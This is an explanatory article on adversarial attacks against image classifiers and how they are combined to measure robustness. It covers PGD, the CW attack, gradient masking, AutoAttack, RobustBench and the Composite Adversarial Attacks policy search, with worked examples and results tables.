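# Combining adversarial attacks through learned weights, and using the result to measure robustness

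## How attacks are used to measure robustness

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, give any label they chose by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

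Researchers have since proposed many defences, and they judge a defence mostly by attacking it and counting how many images the classifier still gets right. A weak attack makes a weak defence look strong, and an attack that works well on one defence may fail on another. Several groups have therefore built stronger attacks by combining existing ones, called base attacks. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), runs a fixed set of four base attacks. A meta-attack instead uses a search or learning procedure to select base attacks, order them or mix their outputs. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) learns the mixing weights by gradient descent.

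### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Write an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The classifier computes a score gₖ(x) for each class k and answers with the highest-scoring class. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x when

argmaxₖ gₖ(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

with every pixel of x′ still between 0 and 1. Here d is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, spell out the assumption behind the budget: a change this small does not alter what the image shows, so it should not alter the label either.

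Most work measures the size of a change to an image by its ℓ∞ norm or its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any one pixel changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For example, an image might have three grey pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.99). Changing every pixel by 0.03, to (0.53, 0.17, 0.96), has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of √(3 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.052. Changing only the first pixel, to (0.54, 0.20, 0.99), has a norm of 0.04 by both measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.045 allows only the second.

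The gap widens with the size of the image. A picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Budgets in different norms are not comparable by their numbers. (Papers on CIFAR-10 write the common ℓ∞ budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the pixel scale.)

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend using these limits by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Neither norm closely matches human vision, so DASH relies on the similarity measures SSIM, LPIPS and FID.

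### One step of PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search inside a budget. It starts at the original image or at a random point nearby and repeatedly moves the pixels so as to raise a loss, while the network's weights stay fixed. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, one step is

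xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the nearest point within the budget. Keep the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.99), set ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and suppose the attack has reached (0.525, 0.190, 0.995).

1. Gradient: backpropagation gives the slope of the loss in each pixel, say (2.0, −0.4, 0.1).
2. Sign: only the directions survive, (+1, −1, +1).
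3. Step: each pixel moves by 0.01, to (0.535, 0.180, 1.005).
4. Projection: the first pixel may not exceed 0.50 + 0.03, so it returns to 0.530. The second lies within its range. The third may not exceed 1. The result is (0.530, 0.180, 1.000).

Taking the sign moves the third pixel as far as the first, although its slope is twenty times smaller. This wastes nothing under ℓ∞, because each pixel has its own limit and moving one doesn't reduce how far another can move. Under ℓ2, all pixels share a single limit, so the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single signed step of the full size ε.

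### The CW objective and the decision boundary

PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, CW for short, looks for the smallest change that works. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

over the change δ, with a constant c that sets the balance between the two terms. The function f works on the logits Z, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, gives it as

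f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(x′) + κ, 0 ).

This is zero exactly when some wrong class scores at least κ higher than the correct one, where κ is the confidence margin. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks.

Suppose κ = 0, the correct class has logit 3.0, and the next-highest class has logit 2.2. Then f = 0.8, and minimising f moves the image towards the other class. After a few steps the logits are 2.4 and 2.5, so the image is misclassified and f = max(−0.1, 0) = 0. Small changes to the image no longer affect f, so its gradient is zero. Only the distance term now affects the search, and it moves the image back towards the original. If the image crosses back to the correct side, f becomes positive and minimising it again moves the image towards the other class. The search settles at the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal.

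Adversarial examples at the decision boundary are fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a slight further change may restore the right label. When attacks are run one after another, CW with κ = 0 may receive an image that the model already misclassifies. If it measures distance from that image, both terms of its loss are already at their minimum, so it returns the image unchanged. Nafi and colleagues include CW with this setting among DASH's base attacks.

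Some papers also use the abbreviation more loosely. They keep only the difference of logits and maximise it with PGD inside a fixed budget, instead of searching for a minimal change. Mądry and colleagues do this in the results below.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues instead solve

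min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and a normal gradient step on the perturbed images then updates the weights. The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. By 2020, Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated, and most of the models in later sections were trained with variants of it.

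### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The goal is to measure the true robust accuracy, which is the share it would classify correctly under every possible attack within the budget. Trying every allowed image is infeasible, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels within a budget of 8. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of these images. If it succeeds, an adversarial example exists, but if it fails, it may have missed one. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack that finds more adversarial examples lowers this bound toward the true value.

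Mądry and colleagues' figures for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how much the bound can vary at a fixed budget of 8.

| Attack | Steps | Network used to make the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD on the CW loss | 30 | The network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD | 20 | The network itself | 45.8% |
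| PGD | 7 | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD | 7 | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by ten points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, accounts for such overestimates. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest known accuracy, which may come from another attack. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists. Methods for such proofs exist, but in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations.

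Many attack papers instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images that end up misclassified. The ASR equals 100% minus robust accuracy only if the attacked images are the whole test set. Under 20-step PGD, the network above misclassifies 54.2% of all test images, including the 12.7% it misclassified before the attack. If one attacks only the images it first classified correctly, the ASR is (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or 47.5%. Papers use both conventions, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which images the paper counted.

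### White-box attacks and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. White-box attacks are the default for measuring robustness, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

A black-box attacker lacks that access, but can query the model and observe its outputs. The attacker can also make adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and transfer them to the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained surrogates with 800 queries to commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the transferred examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

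Transfer works less well against a defended model. In the table, seven-step PGD lowers accuracy to 50.0% when it runs on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when it runs on a copy. Examples from the copy trained only on clean images barely lowered accuracy. Transfer also depends on the confidence margin κ. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the transfer rate between them rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

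### Gradient masking

With white-box access, PGD uses the model's gradients to search for adversarial examples. If a defence masks its gradients, they no longer give PGD a useful direction, even though adversarial examples still exist. PGD then fails, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

Scaling up the logits can cause this. Suppose a network gives logits (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, so that p_y is about 0.84. If we multiply every logit by 100, the ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network classifies every image as before. But p_y now differs from 1 by about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero, and PGD does not move. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

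Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, failed in the same way. It had appeared to cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits nearly 100 times larger. Their attack, which works on logits directly, succeeded on every image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, and this step has no usable derivative. When it was combined with adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Examples transferred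 from another model lowered that to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack is working properly. They then used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass to get useful gradients, which lowered accuracy to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is one of several warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The others are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not, and an attack that falls short of 100% success with an unlimited perturbation budget. With no limit, an attacker can replace every picture with the same grey square, so a failure there must come from the search.

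Their attack on thermometer encoding was adaptive, meaning they designed it by hand around one known defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later did the same for thirteen more. Combining attacks is meant to give some of the same benefit without designing an attack by hand for each defence.

### Three ways of combining attacks

It was unclear at first whether combining attacks would help. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has not held up well for standard PGD. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended models and got an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the CW loss. Changing only the loss lowered accuracy by more than four points, so different attacks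 probably miss different images.

The simplest way to combine attacks is to run each one separately and keep any success. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, and together they leave 30%. The combination is always at least as strong as its strongest attack. But no attack builds on another's result, so the combination fails on any image that resists each attack separately.

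Attacks can also run in sequence, each starting from the output of the one before. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM after a spatial attack, which applies a geometric transformation to the image. This produced a 26% higher error rate than running the two separately and keeping the successes of either. They attribute this to the earlier attack leaving the image close to the decision boundary, where the later one has an easier start. The changes add up, so a sequence needs a projection between attacks to stay within the budget. A later attack can also undo an earlier success, unless the procedure saves the intermediate images.

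The remaining option is to take a weighted average of the attacks' outputs. If PGD returns (0.53, 0.17, 0.96) for the three-pixel image and CW returns (0.51, 0.20, 0.98), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give (0.524, 0.179, 0.966). As long as the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a mixture of images within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget is also within that budget. However, the model can classify the mixture correctly even when it misclassifies every image in it. Mixing therefore doesn't guarantee success whenever one attack succeeds, as keeping any successful output does, and the result depends heavily on the weights. But the mixture varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can tune them. Nafi and colleagues' DASH mixes outputs this way at every stage and passes the mixture to the next, so it is also a sequence.

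## AutoAttack: a fixed ensemble with no learned weights

AutoAttack runs four attacks separately and keeps any adversarial example they find. It learns no weights, and its settings stay the same for every model. Croce and Hein fixed the settings because they had seen that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines evaluated their own defences badly. They blamed this on the need to tune an attack for each defence. Mao and colleagues and Nafi and colleagues later compared their own combinations with AutoAttack.

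| Component | What it looks for | What it needs from the model | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy within the budget | Gradients | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The highest DLR loss within the budget, for one chosen wrong class at a time | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | The nearest image that the model gives a chosen wrong class | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
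| Square | Any adversarial example within the budget | Class scores only | 5,000 queries |

### APGD's step-size rule

Standard PGD takes steps of a fixed size. Croce and Hein found that the result depends heavily on that size, and that the loss soon levels off, so extra iterations add little. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with very large steps and shrinks them when progress slows. In its ℓ∞ form, one iteration is

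z = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second line mixes in a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the range within which a pixel's value may change.

At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves η if either of these holds:

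- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving η, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the search explore the whole allowed region, and the shorter later ones let it converge.

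With a budget of 8/255, η starts at 16/255. If the loss rises in only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), η drops to 8/255 and the search returns to its best image so far. If the loss then rises in 15 of the next 19 steps (79%), η stays at 8/255.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with standard PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table shows the models' average robust accuracy under each attack. For PGD, it uses the fixed-step version that most often did best.

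| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss matters more than the step-size rule. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowers the average by more than five points, while the step-size rule lowers it by one or two. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with very large steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search, which can succeed where a defence has made the gradients unhelpful.

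### Why rescaling defeats cross-entropy but not DLR

The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where z is the list of logits and pᵢ is the probability of class i. For the logits (3, 1, 0) from the earlier example of gradient masking, the three coefficients are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, and multiplying the logits by 100 rounds them all to zero. In exact arithmetic, tiny coefficients would not matter to an ℓ∞ attack, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. But the sign of a rounded zero is zero.

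Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ ),

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. For (3, 1, 0) the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. For (300, 100, 0) it is −200/300, which is the same number, and its gradient is the same too. Adding a constant to every logit also changes nothing. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right, and becomes positive only when the model is wrong. Maximising it favours images on which the second class has caught up with the first while the third lags behind.

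The numerator alone is the CW loss, which also avoids the rounding problem in this example but is less dependable. On individual models, robust accuracy under the CW loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

Cross-entropy and DLR give very different results on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose logits are too large. The network classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, APGD-CE lowers accuracy only to 79.67%, while targeted APGD-DLR lowers it to 41.16%.

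A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class t. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the denominator z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal if t ranked third, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would vanish. AutoAttack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack left a lower robust accuracy than five restarts of the untargeted attack, in one case by 12 points.

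### FAB and Square

FAB, like the CW attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the decision boundary near the current image as flat and estimates the nearest point on it. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 0.48, and the slope of that lead in three pixels is (10, −4, 2). Changing each pixel by d in the direction that shrinks the lead reduces it by 16d, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.03 in ℓ∞. Real boundaries curve, so FAB repeats the estimate from each new position. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if it lies within the budget. The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradients of all the logits at every iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the targeted version considers one wrong class at a time.

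Square needs no gradients. According to *Square Attack* (2019), the first black-box attacks of this type estimated the gradient by sampling noise around the image, which takes many queries. Square instead changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. It is the weakest of the four components on most models, but a defence that only masks its gradients gives no protection against it.

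### Counting an image as broken

An image counts as broken if at least one component finds an adversarial example for it. Suppose we test a model on ten images. The model misclassifies image 10 before any attack, and the components break the following images.

| Component | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy under this component alone | Robust accuracy after this and all earlier rows |
|---|---|---|---|
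| APGD-CE | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Targeted FAB | 1, 2, 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Square | 2, 5 | 70% | 40% |

AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy of 40%, because only images 6 to 9 survive all the attacks. Square is the weakest attack in this example, but it lowers the robust accuracy by ten points because it alone breaks image 5. FAB breaks more images than Square but doesn't lower the robust accuracy, because other attacks also break every image it breaks.

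AutoAttack saves time by running each component only on the images that the network has classified correctly so far. Each component starts from the original image. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a faster version that has only two components. The network classified 46 images correctly. APGD-CE broke 19 of them, and APGD-DLR then broke one of the remaining 27, which left a robust accuracy of 26/50, or 52%.

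### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the rest from the published code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one model without a drop, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that takes far more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but hardly drops of 30 points.

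The table shows robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 models. The budget is 8/255 for all of them except k-winners-take-all, where it is 0.031. That defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes.

| Defence | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
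| Standard adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| A new training loss, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

Using diverse attacks helps most against unusual defences. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB breaks nothing and Square accounts for most of the successful attacks. On the last model, APGD-CE leaves accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD-DLR breaks every image. Targeted APGD-DLR is the most dependable component overall. It is never more than 12 points behind the best component on any model, whereas APGD-CE is up to 89 points behind.

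On ordinary adversarially trained models, running all four attacks gains very little. For each of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was at most 0.24 points lower than under targeted APGD-DLR alone. Most of AutoAttack's improvement over the original papers' evaluations of these models therefore came from a better single attack. To do much better on them, a meta-attack has to find adversarial examples that all four components miss.

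### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same output.
- It does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

They argue that defences outside these limits, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The conditions exclude many of the defences that AutoAttack is most likely to misjudge. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it provides no information about the excluded defences.

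The leading models in spring 2026 were as follows, all under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Budget | Architecture | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | April 2026 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | May 2026 |

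The ImageNet figure comes from RobustBench's collection of downloadable models, which omits a few leaderboard entries. The ImageNet budget is half that of the other two rows, so the figures are not directly comparable. In late 2020 the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench scored 65.87%, about eight points lower than the current leader, which was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images.

RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy. For 94 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, that figure is within 0.15 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. This is some evidence that AutoAttack's estimates are accurate, but for many entries nobody may have tried a stronger attack.

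### Defences that AutoAttack misjudges

Three of the five exceptions on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard illustrate different failures of AutoAttack on models with unhelpful gradients.

MeanSparse adds an operator to a trained network that suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. Added to the current CIFAR-10 leader, it appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. The figure falls to 73.10%, below the original network's, under APGD with a smooth approximation of the operator in the backward pass, a technique that Athalye and colleagues used on thermometer encoding. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, against 42.67% for the network without it. RobustBench does not mark these entries in its column for potentially unreliable evaluations.

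Another entry adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.28%. Adding adversarial examples that APGD generated on the network without the block lowers this to 64.20%, a sign of gradient masking.

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of k-winners-take-all because it doesn't run Square, one of its component attacks, for long enough. RobustBench lowers the robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40% with one restart of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square. Croce and Hein had seen the same problem in 2020, when they gave Square ten restarts and twice as many queries and got 8.0% on 500 images. A fixed ensemble needs no tuning, but it cannot give more restarts or queries to the component that works against a particular defence.

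A randomised defence can give the same image a different label each time, so one successful attempt proves little. In their 2020 tests of nine such cases, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 random runs before each APGD step. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation restores the correct label. The adapted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. Their code, documented in *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), includes a separate version for randomised models. It runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, so it has much less diversity than the full ensemble.

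Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an example is adversarial from a single evaluation. Suppose an early component finds an example that fools a randomised model in 30% of runs, and it happens to do so when AutoAttack checks. AutoAttack then stops attacking that image, although a later component might have found an example that works in 90% of runs. When someone evaluates the saved example again, the model will usually get it right and look more robust than it is. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues also found that most defences that randomly transform the image are weak, with too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

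Defences that adapt to each input are harder still. Some run an optimisation loop at test time to clean up the image before classifying it. Computing gradients through every step of the loop is slow and uses a lot of memory, but an attack that ignores the loop uses the gradient of a different function from the one being attacked. AutoAttack has no component for this, so RobustBench excludes such defences.

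Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. In September 2021 they added automatic checks that warn the user when the standard version may be unsuitable. Croce and colleagues also warn that new defences might overadapt to AutoAttack, since its components are public and never change. They therefore invite adaptive attacks on the models in RobustBench, especially where the checks raise a warning.

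## Composite Adversarial Attacks: searching for a sequence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, and each of them starts from the original image. Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), which Mao and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, changes both of these things. A search algorithm picks the attacks and their settings, and the attacks run in sequence. (*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses the same abbreviation for a different attack, which combines semantic perturbations.)

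### A policy and its budget

Mao and colleagues call a sequence of attacks a policy. Each attack Aᵢ in a policy has a magnitude εᵢ, which limits how far it may change the image it receives, and a number of steps tᵢ. A policy of three attacks computes

s(x) = A₃( A₂( A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂ ); ε₃, t₃ ).

The search doesn't choose step sizes, because the attacks adjust their own as they run, much as APGD does.

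The changes from successive attacks add up, so between attacks CAA projects the image back into the perturbation budget. For the earlier three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.99), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 means that each pixel must stay within 0.03 of its original value.

1. The first attack returns (0.53, 0.17, 0.96), which is within the budget.
2. The second attack starts there and returns (0.56, 0.18, 0.98). It has moved no pixel by more than 0.03, but the first pixel is now 0.06 away from the original.
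3. Re-projection clips the first pixel to 0.53, and the next attack starts from (0.53, 0.18, 0.98).

Under an ℓ2 budget, re-projection shrinks every component of the total change by the same factor. For example, if the limit is 0.045 and the total change is (0.06, −0.02, −0.01), which has length 0.064, CAA multiplies the change by about 0.70.

Clipping or a later attack can undo an earlier success, so Mao and colleagues keep the output of every attack in the policy and count an image as broken if any output fools the model. CAA is therefore partly an ensemble too, and a policy is never weaker than its first attack alone.

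### Ninety million policies

For ℓ∞ budgets, the search chooses from seven operations:

- FGSM and PGD.
- MI, a version of PGD with momentum.
- CW, here meaning PGD on the CW loss.
- MultiTargeted, which runs PGD against several wrong classes in turn, each time maximising that class's logit minus the correct one. Mao and colleagues use nine target classes.
- SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from pairs of queries.
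- The identity, which returns the image unchanged and so lets the search find shorter policies.

Each operation has eight possible magnitudes and eight possible step counts. At a budget of 8/255, the magnitudes run from 1/255 to 8/255, and a gradient-based attack can take from 25 to 200 steps, in increments of 25. With seven operations, there are 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 options for each position in the sequence, and 448³, or about 90 million, for a policy of three attacks. Many of these are duplicates, since FGSM always takes one step and the identity has no settings, but tens of millions of different policies remain. Mao and colleagues needed eight hours to test 100 random policies. At that rate, testing all 90 million would take about 820 years.

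### The NSGA-II search

CAA searches this space with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. The search minimizes both robust accuracy and the number of attack steps.

1. The algorithm draws 20 random policies and tests each on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. It picks parents by tournament, which means that it compares a few policies and takes the best of them.
3. It creates ten new policies by crossover and mutation. Suppose one parent is MultiTargeted (50 steps), CW (100), PGD (25) and the other is PGD (75), MultiTargeted (25), CW (125). Cutting both after the first attack and joining the pieces gives MultiTargeted (50), MultiTargeted (25), CW (125). Mutation then changes single entries at random.
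4. It tests the new policies, pools them with the old ones and keeps the best 20.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 40 generations.

The fourth step needs a way to rank policies on two objectives at once. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), whose own search builds on NSGA-II, describes the two criteria NSGA-II uses, non-dominated sorting and crowding distance. If one policy leaves an accuracy of 50.5% after 300 steps and another leaves 50.6% after 400, the first dominates the second, because it leaves a lower accuracy in fewer steps. A third policy that leaves 50.0% after 500 steps is stronger but slower than the first, so neither dominates the other. NSGA-II keeps undominated policies first. Among policies that this sorting ranks equally, it prefers those with a large crowding distance, meaning that few other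 policies have similar results, and this keeps the population varied.

The search ends with a set of undominated policies, and Mao and colleagues choose the one that minimises

L = −(number of misclassified images) + α × (total steps).

Composite Adversarial Attacks sets α to 0.001 for ℓ∞ attacks. Taken literally, this makes one more misclassified image worth 1,000 steps, but three gradient-based attacks can take at most 600 steps in total. The number of steps would then do little more than break ties between sequences that cause the same number of misclassifications.

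In total, the search tests about 420 policies, or one in every 214,000.

### The policy it found and its results

Mao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and ran the search on it. The best policy was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, then CW for 125, all at the full magnitude of 8/255. They then applied this policy unchanged to other defended models, and also ran a new search on each.

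| Defence | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | AutoAttack | CAA, policy from the ResNet-50 | CAA, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |
| MMA, which trains for a large margin | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
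| JEM, an energy-based model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8.15% | 7.47% | 7.28% |
| Standard adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |
| Feature denoising | ImageNet, 4/255 | 21.54% | 19.41% | 19.27% |

Mao and colleagues claimed these results were a new state of the art at the time. In the first row, the gain over AutoAttack is 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000. The gains are about as small on the other two models that use ordinary variants of adversarial training, but they exceed half a point on MMA and JEM.

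The ImageNet gains are larger, at about two points. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the larger images and greater number of classes, which leave more room for different attacks to find different adversarial examples. But they tested only 1,000 images, so a single run can only give multiples of 0.1%. Figures such as 40.03% must be averages over several runs or come from a different set of images. If AutoAttack's figure comes from different images, part of the gap could be chance.

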